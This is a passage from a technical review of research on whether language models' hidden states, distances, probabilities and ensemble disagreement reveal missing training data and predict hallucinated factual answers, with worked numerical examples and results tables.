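$W$ is a table of slopes, each giving how much one number in $o$ changes when one number in $s$ changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues averaged the slopes over eight examples of each relation and found $b$ in a similar way. The averaged slopes tend to be too small, so $\beta$ scales them up.

For example, suppose each hidden state were a single number. If the model turns an $s$ of 1 into 3.1 with a slope of 2.1, and an $s$ of 2 into 5.0 with a slope of 1.9, the average slope is 2.0. Subtracting each slope times its $s$ from the model's result leaves 1.0 and 1.2, which average to a $b$ of 1.1. With $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts 9.1 for an $s$ of 4. If the model's own result is close to 9.1, and the formula's predictions are also close for other musicians, the relation is nearly linear.

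The main test is whether the formula can be used to change the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues used it to edit the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model should say "guitar", then checked whether it did. A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

In OLMo-7B, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together. The correlation was lower for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, the score was typically above 0.9. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds also held for versions saved early in training, so the number of appearances seemed to matter more than when they occurred.

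These results compare whole relations, so they don't show that, among musicians, the link from a famous player to an instrument is more linear than the link from an obscure one. A model can also know a fact when the linear structure is weak. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time with a few examples in the prompt, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was just 44%.

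Merullo and colleagues then tried to estimate counts for individual terms. They fitted one statistical model using the log-probability of the correct answer and the language model's accuracy, and another that added measures of linearity, then tested both on relations left out of the fitting. With the linearity measures, the estimated count for the answer term was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, and the typical error was about eightfold. Without them, the typical error was 67-fold, and the estimates were barely better than guessing the average count.

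This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about frequency that is hard to recover from output probabilities. It is consistent with the finding that probabilities fall for rarer facts when other things are equal, because the 24 relations also differ in how many answers are plausible.

But the count of an answer term doesn't measure how much the training data supports a particular fact. For Menangle Park, a place in Australia, the method estimated that "Australia" occurred 3.0 million times in GPT-J's training data. That is close to the true count of 3.6 million, but most of those mentions have nothing to do with Menangle Park. Estimates for the same term could also vary a lot with the subject. The method estimated 5,826 occurrences of "Princess Diana" when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094.

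The method could not reliably predict how often a subject and its answer appear together, which is a closer measure of support for a fact. When Merullo and colleagues fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, 68% of its estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 67% when they guessed the average every time. When they fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, the figures were 76% and 57%, with large variation between runs. The method also needs the correct answer as an input, so a user can't use it to check whether an unverified answer has much support.

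### A graded signal or a simple switch?

A signal could separate famous from fabricated names almost perfectly whether it rises steadily with training support or switches on once a name passes some level of exposure. The Bielik results fit both explanations because the study's lists have a gap between famous and obscure names. Ferrando and colleagues created a similar gap when they discarded names that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* treated familiarity as a matter of degree by estimating how well a model could answer common questions about a subject. But this measures knowledge rather than training coverage, and a model can learn more about one subject than about another with equal coverage.

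Brzezinka's follow-up filled the gap. It sorted real names from each of the same four domains into ten equal groups by their page views on Polish Wikipedia over 12 months. Brzezinka trained probes to separate the three most popular groups from fabricated names, then checked whether the scores rose with page views across all the real names. The results for the largest model in each family were:

| Model | Real vs fabricated names (AUROC) | Rank correlation with page views, real names only |
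|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.11 |

PLLuM is a family of models that received extra training on Polish text, while Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are general multilingual models. In Bielik 11B, scores rose with popularity across the whole range. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, real names scored higher than fabricated ones, but the most popular names scored barely higher than the least popular. These two models might respond similarly to any real Polish name that appeared in their training data. The flat scores could also arise if the probes relied mostly on spelling, since even rarely read articles have real Polish names as titles.

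Model size did not explain the difference. The correlation was 0.08 for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 with 14 billion, but 0.35 for the smallest Bielik model, which has 1.5 billion. Within the Bielik family, the correlation did rise with size, to 0.57.

Mozafari and colleagues found that page views barely track real counts among the rarest names, so even a signal that tracked real counts perfectly would not correlate perfectly with page views. A pilot with the well-known and obscure names from the earlier study gave an average correlation of 0.75, but the gap between those two groups probably inflated it.

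The best evidence that training text produces the grading comes from comparing the PLLuM models with the models they were built on. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in its PLLuM version. The names, page views and architecture were the same within each pair, so they can't explain the increase. However, the PLLuM models were also separately trained as assistants, which may account for some of it, and nobody counted how often each name appeared in the added Polish text.

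## Can missing training data be measured directly?

Brzezinka trained probes on names already sorted into well known, obscure and fabricated. Nobody has such a list for everything a model might write about. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate directly where training data is sparse, either by measuring how far a hidden state lies from the hidden states of familiar text or by checking where separately trained models disagree.

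### Distance from familiar text

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much familiar text itself varies. Researchers collect hidden states from a set of reference texts and compute their average, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The score for a new hidden state $h$ is

$$\text{MD}(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

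Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, $a$ and $b$. In the reference texts both average zero with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they are usually high together or low together. The score is then $(a^2 - 1.6ab + b^2)/0.36$. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but (1, 1) scores 1.1 and (1, −1) scores 10, because the reference texts rarely have one number high and the other low.

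Some text would be unusual in any collection, for example because it contains rare symbols. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the text's distance from a broad background collection, such as general web text. In the table, the background has the same average, a variance of 2 for each number and no covariance.

| Hidden state | Distance from reference | Distance from background | Relative distance |
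|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| (1, −1) | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| (4, 4) | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.8 |

The least familiar point is (4, 4) by plain distance and (1, −1) by relative distance. The point (1, −1) is ordinary for general text but unusual for the reference texts.

To measure training support, the reference texts would have to represent the pretraining data, and they usually don't. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) note that pretraining data is enormous and rarely public. They instead used the model's own answers to each task's training questions, at most a few thousand per task, and kept only those that were correct or good enough. Their score therefore measures how much a new answer resembles the model's good answers to similar questions, and it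 requires labels of right and wrong. When they kept all the answers, the results were worse on every task, and much worse on medical questions and TruthfulQA.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. Earlier methods averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer and measured a single distance, which in these tests was usually no better than guessing. Measuring the distance for each token and then averaging worked better on almost every dataset, usually at the middle layers. The final method combined the distances from all layers in a regression trained to predict answer quality.

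To score the methods, they discarded the most uncertain answers first and measured the quality of those that remained. A score of 1 means the order was ideal, and 0 means it was no better than random. On TriviaQA's factual questions, Llama's answer probability scored 0.69 and relative distance scored 0.39. Together they scored 0.70, so adding distance made almost no difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the two scored 0.41 and 0.50 separately but 0.82 together. When they trained the regression on other tasks, this combination ranked below probability alone on average, although a different way of combining the two scores still ranked above probability alone. The method adds 5 to 8% overhead to running the model, whereas methods that sample several answers add at least 315%.

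A broader comparison was less favourable. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on three post-trained models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The four tasks were short factual questions, long answers on Wikipedia topics, questions about things that don't exist, and answers based on supplied documents. Mahalanobis distance and relative distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

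The plain probability of the whole answer had one of the highest average AUROCs, but its rank varied a lot. How well a score did on one task barely predicted how well it did on another. For Llama 2 13B's answers based on documents, the number of tokens in the answer had a higher AUROC (0.75) than every uncertainty score.

Agnimo and colleagues tested distance methods that compare one representation of the whole input or response with the reference, so their result isn't direct evidence against the token-level version. They also compared the scores with hallucinations rather than with counts of training text, so a score could track training support and still rank low in this test.

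### Why distance can miss unfamiliar facts

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that distance does badly because the model itself generates the hallucinated answers. These answers can have typical hidden states even when they are false.

The Mahalanobis distance may also miss unfamiliar names because hidden states have so many dimensions. Suppose a model has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and unfamiliar names differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in a single direction. A probe that reads this direction would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in all 4,096 directions. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, familiar names score about 4,096 on average, with a standard deviation of about 90, and unfamiliar names average only 9 points higher. The AUROC is then 0.53. So the distance could miss a familiarity signal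 even if it is strong, as probes suggest it is.

A network can also discard the difference altogether. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which a network maps inputs unlike its training data to almost the same internal representation as familiar ones. In the two-number example, suppose a later layer keeps only the sum $a + b$. The unfamiliar point (1, −1) becomes 0, the average of the reference texts, while the familiar point (1, 1) becomes 2. No distance computed from that layer could identify (1, −1) as unfamiliar. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows that the representations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in a network trained without a constraint on its representations, and that the overlap disappears in a network trained with one.

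The remedy in this line of work is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch differences between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two inputs. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps similar inputs close together so that the network can generalise. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) combines such a constraint with an output layer that becomes less certain as inputs get further from the training data. The 2021 feature-collapse paper uses a similar method, which was better than comparable ones at telling photographs of house numbers from the photographs of objects it had trained on.

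This remedy would be hard to apply to facts. It has to be part of training, so it can't be added to a finished model, and it needs a measure of distance between inputs that reflects how familiar they are. For example, "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" are similar strings but differ in familiarity. Existing language models respond differently to the two, so the collapse is not complete, at least for such titles.

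### When unfamiliar text gets a high probability

The probability that a model gives to a whole text does not directly measure whether similar text was in the training data. Training raises the probability of the training text, but the most probable text need not resemble anything in the training data. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Its negative log-probability is about 15 bits, compared with about 47 bits for a typical sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails. A detector that flagged only improbable sequences would not flag 100 heads, although that sequence should come up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Very repetitive or formulaic text can get a high probability in the same way.

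Extreme cases of missing training data are easy to detect. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) gave Gemma-2B random token sequences. The model's loss was 18.8 bits per token on these sequences, compared with 6.4 on English web text. Assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary would give a loss of 18.0. The random input also activated internal features outside the set they had collected from ordinary English, and their formula's penalty for such features rose more than tenfold.

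Unlike random tokens, a false biography has normal grammar, a plausible name and dates in the right format. Formulaic wording can make it fairly probable, as with the fabricated history that Chen and colleagues tested. A low probability for gibberish is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities would expose an invented fact.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question, such as copies trained from different random starting points. If several answers are acceptable, well-trained models should divide the probability among them in similar ways. If the models lack knowledge, each may favor a different answer. Comparing the models can therefore separate some epistemic uncertainty from variety among acceptable answers.

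For $S$ models with predictions $q_1, \dots, q_S$ and an average prediction $\bar q$, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(q_s) + \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \text{KL}(q_s \,\Vert\, \bar q)$$

The first part is the models' average entropy. The second is their disagreement. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Here are three cases with two models, in bits:

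| Case | Predictions | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two acceptable answers | both 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Different answers learned | 90/10 and 10/90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Birthday absent from training | both 1/365 for each date | 8.51 | 8.51 | 0 |

The entropy of the average can't distinguish the first two cases, but disagreement can. The last case is a serious problem for measuring missing data, because the models' predictions agree perfectly even though neither model has learned the birthday, which one document could have supplied. Disagreement alone can't distinguish an unknown birthday from a question with 365 acceptable answers.

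Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the uncertainty that disagreement reveals "visible" and the rest "invisible". They measure both using the loss:

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E)$$

$\bar L$ is the models' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The first bracket on the right is the visible part and the second is the invisible part. In the 90/10 case, suppose the first answer is the only correct one, so that $E$ is zero. The two models' losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which average 1.74 bits, and their combined prediction has a loss of 1 bit. The visible part, which comes from the models' disagreement, is therefore 0.74 of the 1.74 bits. For the absent birthday, the visible part is zero of the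 8.51 bits.

They compared pairs of public models on web text from August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have trained on. Disagreement fell as models grew, but invisible uncertainty fell faster. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size would cut disagreement by 31% and invisible uncertainty by 42%. Disagreement would then reveal a growing share of what models have not learned. How fast that share grows depends on $E$, whose value for real text is unknown.

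In the larger public models, disagreement was also better than a single model's entropy at predicting where that model's predictions differed most from a much larger model's. Disagreement could be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary text. Sparser training data could explain this difference, but the study did not count how much of this material each model was trained on, and these texts are unusual in other ways too.

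### Cheaper ensembles

Training several large models from scratch is too expensive for most purposes. A cheaper option is to train one model part of the way and then continue it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with small models of their own. If the copies share a fraction $b/T$ of their training, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

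$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Copies of a model that split halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent models, and copies that split with a tenth of training left disagreed about 82% less. LoRA adapters, which are small trainable add-ons to a finished model, disagreed a quarter to half as much as copies that split late and kept training all their parameters. These methods probably miss much of the uncertainty that independent training would reveal, because the copies inherit the same mistakes.

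*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, by Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), uses draft models instead. These are small models that propose the next few tokens for a larger model to check, which speeds up text generation. Park and colleagues estimate the larger model's uncertainty by adding the disagreement among the draft models to the divergence between their average prediction and the larger model's. To make the draft models differ, they trained each on a separate portion of answers that the larger model had written.

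The tests used GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the larger model and 3-billion-parameter drafts. Training the drafts brought the estimates closer to their target, cutting the typical error from 0.33 to 0.20. But it did not improve the detection of wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts and 0.785 with untrained ones. A method that runs altered copies of the 8B model several times reached 0.782. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the AUROC was 0.778, and the method used 42% less computation than the one with altered copies.

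The target is a questionable measure of missing data. Park and colleagues defined "true" uncertainty as the disagreement among copies of the 8B model with random noise added to their parameters. These copies share all their training, so a fact missing from the original's training data is missing from every copy. The results show that small models can use little compute to imitate an estimate that takes much more, but not how well that estimate reflects a lack of training data.

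### Using a larger model as the reference

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model to identify what a smaller one didn't know. A small model's uncertainty after "Vänern is the largest lake in" probably comes from ignorance, because there is essentially one right continuation, whereas many continuations are possible after "Vänern is". Where the small model was uncertain about a token but the larger model was confident, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as epistemic.

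They then trained a probe to predict this label from the small model's hidden states alone. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. To keep the probe from relying on simple cues, they used only tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, and balanced the two groups by the preceding token.

A linear probe on LLaMA 7B's hidden states predicted the confidence of the 30-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.94 and the 65-billion-parameter model with 0.93. The best cutoff on the 7B model's own entropy reached 0.54 for each. Probes trained on Wikipedia still reached 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, question-and-answer forums and European Parliament proceedings. This is good evidence that the hidden states distinguish missing knowledge from text with several plausible continuations in ways that entropy does not.

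However, the test left out tokens where the larger model was only moderately confident. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy with the largest model fell from the high 80s to about 75%. In later experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, disagreement between models beat a probe of this kind at larger model sizes.

The labels also reflect model size more than missing data. The small and large models in each pair came from the same family and were trained on the same data. When the larger model is confident and the smaller one isn't, the likely explanation is that both were trained on the relevant text but only the larger one learned enough from it. If a birthday was missing from that data, both models should be uncertain, and the method would treat the date as if it had many acceptable values.

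Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model and no training. They took one of the small model's likely next tokens, put a copy of the prompt completed with that token before the original prompt, and checked whether the model repeated the token. They expected a model to repeat it when it lacked the relevant fact, but to keep its probability spread out when it had learned that many continuations were possible. For LLaMA 7B, the test predicted the larger models' confidence with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy. For the Pythia models, it was close to guessing, at 0.53 to 0.54. In principle, the test could detect a birthday missing from every model's training data, because a model with no information about the date could still copy the suggested one. The experiment couldn't check this because its labels again came from the larger models.

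## Does familiarity show whether the answer is right?

A model can recognise a name without having learned accurate facts about the person. In the Bielik models that Brzezinka tested, the familiarity signal was almost as strong in the smallest model as in the largest. But across five answers per athlete, the smallest model avoided significant errors for only 6 of the 42 well-known athletes, compared with 33 for the largest. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship for Robert Lewandowski.

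Familiarity should still help predict correct answers across all subjects, because models know more about famous people than obscure ones. It is less clear whether anything in the hidden states distinguishes right answers from wrong ones when the subject is familiar.

### Wrong answers that come from recall

A model should complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu". Geva and colleagues (2023) divide this kind of recall into three steps. In the early layers, the hidden states at the name's tokens collect information linked to Obama. In the middle layers, attention heads copy some of it to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then pick out the birthplace and turn it into a probability for the next token.

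Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the same steps can produce a false answer. Obama and Chicago appear together in many texts, so a model may complete a sentence about his birthplace with "Chicago". They call this an associated hallucination, because the answer comes from a strong learned link to the subject. They also give "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct answer produced by the same link, but he taught law there and took his degrees in New York and Massachusetts, so the example shows how easily a strong association can be mistaken for a fact.

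An unassociated hallucination depends much less on the subject. If a model knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston, it may say she was born in Portland, and it might say the same about many other people.

To sort real errors into these two groups, Cheang and colleagues asked two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 questions, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out relations such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. This is the same formula used for disagreement between two models in an ensemble, but here it compares one model's predictions with and without access to the name. The divergence would be large if blocking moved most of the probability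 from Chicago to other cities, and close to zero if the model gave Portland about the same probability with Brenda Johnston's name blocked.

The cutoff was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated, and the rest counted as unassociated:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

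Cheang and colleagues also divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Errors were much less common for the most popular subjects, but associated errors were more common, although most errors were still unassociated.

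### What detectors miss

Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 new examples of each. They also tested simpler scores that need no access to hidden states. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Unassociated errors vs correct | Associated errors vs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
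| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal worked well for unassociated errors and poorly for associated ones, and the pattern was similar for Mistral. Page views alone did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors, which suggests that much of what the probes detect may be how famous the subject is. Asking the model again helps little with associated errors, probably because a strong association tends to produce the same wrong answer each time.

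If a detector removed every unassociated error and nothing else, LLaMA would have 4,912 answers left. Of these, 1,406 (29%) would still be wrong, compared with 71% of its original answers. For the most popular subjects, about 21% of the remaining answers would be wrong.

A real detector would let more errors through. At a cutoff of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. If it also flagged only 7.5% of associated errors, about 41% of the answers that passed would be wrong.

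Cheang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn to refuse the questions it would get wrong. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, replacing the answers with refusals, and on 1,000 questions with their correct answers unchanged. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors. But it refused only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about as often as it refused questions it had answered correctly (29.5%).

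If those rates held for all 12,293 questions, the model would answer about 4,800 and get 49% of those wrong. It would also withhold about 1,030 correct answers.

Training on associated errors instead was even less successful, with the model refusing only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues suggest that associated errors give the model no common pattern to learn. They found that last-token hidden states at layer 25 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 among unassociated errors and 0.2 among associated errors, where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. An answer that draws heavily on information about one person has a hidden state specific to that person.

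### How much of the contrast is built in?

Some of this contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They sorted errors by how much the answer depended on attention to the name, so attention patterns should separate unassociated errors from correct answers. The hidden state at the last token should also separate them, because it receives the information that attention carries.

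Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention results follow partly from the labels, and they offer two interventions as independent support. They corrupted the hidden states at the name in one test and at the last token in the other. Both interventions changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors. However, the first test is less independent than it seems, because information in these models moves between tokens only through attention. If an answer depends heavily on attention to the name, corrupting the name should change the answer too.

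Two other findings, which required no intervention, better support the claim that the two kinds of error have different causes. The hidden states at the name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. The differences in page views also fit the idea that unassociated errors mostly concern people about whom the model learned little.

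The weak detection of associated errors is more informative than the strong detection of unassociated ones. A probe could still detect an associated error, as defined, from some other sign that the answer is false, but the probes found only a little. The cutoff may have made their task harder, however, because every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, and many correct answers must fall below that average. A score that rises with dependence on the name could therefore rank associated errors above correct answers, which may be why answer probability did slightly worse than guessing.

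An AUROC of 0.69 is also clearly better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). The hidden states may contain some information about whether the answer is true, or the probe may have recognised the kind of question. For example, if LLaMA made associated errors more often about spouses than about birth dates, a probe could do better than chance without any information about the answer. The paper's title and abstract describe hidden states as reflecting recall "rather than truthfulness". That is roughly right for these two models and four relations, but the result does not rule out a weaker signal of truth.

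### Are wrong associations as strong as right ones?

Another test, which doesn't depend on blocking attention, counts the Wikipedia pages that mention both the subject and the answer. Ni and colleagues found that models' confidence in wrong answers about films and songs rose with this count. This fits the account of associated errors, but right answers usually have stronger associations by the same measure. When GPT-3.5 named a film's director, the film and the person named typically shared nine pages if the answer was right and two if it was wrong. For songs, the figures were 17 and 4.5.

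The number of shared pages was in fact a better guide to correctness than the model's own confidence in these two domains. Ni and colleagues chose a cutoff for each score and accepted the answers above it. Averaged over six models, this gave the right verdict on the following shares of answers:

| Score | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 81.9% | 80.7% | 68.7% |
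| Pages shared by subject and answer | 87.6% | 87.3% | 62.0% |

So an outside count can detect some errors that the model's confidence misses. The count worked poorly for basketball players, who rarely shared more than a few pages with any city. Ni and colleagues also asked the models to estimate popularity. Combining these estimates with token probability raised the share of correct verdicts across the three domains from 77.1% to 79.0%, compared with 83.7% for the real counts.

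The basketball errors also show that a wrong answer can be popular without being associated with the player. GPT-3.5 named the same well-known cities so often that only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with about 80% of its wrong answers about films and songs. The typical wrong city had pages in 186 language editions of Wikipedia, while the typical correct city had pages in 75. These answers seem to depend more on the city's fame than on the player, so blocking attention to the player's name might change them very little.

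In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation between shared pages and confidence in wrong answers was about as strong at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion. These results are correlations based on Wikipedia rather than on counts from the models' training data. They show that confident errors tend to involve related pairs of names, but not that the shared text caused the confidence.

### A probe that seems to detect errors about famous people

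One result from the Bielik study appears to contradict Cheang and colleagues. In the largest model, a probe separated right from wrong answers about athletes with an AUROC of 0.93. This matches the best figure for LLaMA's unassociated errors, even though all the athletes were well known.

The sample was tiny, with 33 athletes the model had described correctly and 9 it had described incorrectly. Each of the nine is in a ninth of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC, so moving one of them from one end of the ranking to the other could change the score by 0.11. The 0.93 is also the best result from about 50 layers, and the best result with shuffled labels was 0.74.

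The result also depends on what counts as a correct description. The AUROC was 0.93 when Brzezinka required all five of the model's answers to be right. When four were enough, only five athletes counted as wrong, and the AUROC fell to 0.81, below the 0.87 obtained with shuffled labels. Across all four models, the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group had AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.93, and three were no higher than with shuffled labels. Brzezinka calls the 0.93 suggestive, and it is too fragile to be strong evidence against the LLaMA result, which used hundreds of test answers.

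### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Cheang and colleagues did not test whether a model that made an associated error could have answered correctly if asked differently. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly. They asked each question six times, with three example questions in the prompt, and kept those the model answered correctly every time. Then they asked these again in a less direct setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

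The study measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but 10% to 40% of the errors still counted as certain. In Mistral 7B, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the post-trained version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training often makes models overconfident.

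Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors, and some errors will pass any cutoff on an imperfect score. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the confident errors were random. They compared the errors from the child's request with those from a story about two students who need only a modest mark to pass a test. For Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. This suggests that certain questions tend to produce confident errors, and raising the cutoff to remove them would also reject more correct answers.

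Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended this in *HACK* by classifying wrong answers according to whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and whether it is certain of its wrong answer. The first is harder to establish. They counted a question as known if the model got it right in all six attempts, and as unknown if it failed in all six. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

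With different instructions, the models got 4% to 6% of known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of known questions from Natural Questions, a set based on web searches, depending on the model and wording. This happened even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Gemma 2 9B normally called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but when told to be fully correct, it answered "pentagon". The new prompts also contained one example question instead of three, so the new instructions may not explain every new error.

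Simhi and colleagues tested whether the known and unknown questions differed. They shifted the model's internal activity in the average direction from wrong answers towards right ones. This shift adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. This supports the division, although most errors on known questions remained.

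Simhi and colleagues also trained probes to separate errors on known questions from correct answers. A probe trained on errors from one style of prompt worked nearly as well on errors from another, which suggests that hidden states can contain a sign of error even when the model has the relevant knowledge. However, they read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues read it at the last token of the prompt. A mismatch between "Chicago" and a question about Obama's birthplace might become detectable only after the model has written "Chicago".

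### When the right answer was already probable

A model can also give substantial probability to the right answer and still write a wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one case, where the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model gave 0.24 to "Saint", 0.12 to "St" and 0.13 to "C", which could begin "Cathedral". These total about half, but the single most likely token was "Mos", at 0.31, so a model that always picks the most likely token would write that instead.

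Yeom and colleagues called an error a commitment failure if the right answer's first tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2. They tested nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 short factual questions each. Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models, with about a billion parameters, and 41% to 47% in the largest, with 70 or 72 billion. The number of commitment failures rose too, even though the larger models made fewer errors overall.

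These figures overstate how often the models had the right answer available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token matched the right answer, and the error came later. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was close to writing "Smith". The remaining cases, in which the first token didn't match the right answer, were only 3% of all errors in the smallest models, 6% in the largest Qwen model and 10% in the largest Llama model. Some of these may also be coincidences, since a token like "C" can begin many answers.

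In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, Yeom and colleagues compared these remaining errors with correct answers for which the forms of the right answer also had a combined probability of at least 0.2. The most likely single form of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the correct answers. They conclude that these errors occur when the right answer's probability is spread over several forms. But when a wrong token is the most likely one, no form of the right answer can have a probability above 0.5, so part of the gap between the two averages follows from how they chose the cases.

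The comparison of base and post-trained models is more useful for judging confidence. When a wrong answer began with a different token from the right answer, the probability of that wrong first token rose with model size in the post-trained Qwen models, from 0.31 to 0.57, but stayed at about 0.30 in the base models. Larger post-trained models therefore gave these wrong answers more confidently, even when the right answer also had substantial probability.

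### Sorting errors by asking again

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a looser test of what a model knows. They reword a question without adding hints, change the instructions and vary how the model selects tokens. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. If no version produces the right answer but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, they classify the error as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination.

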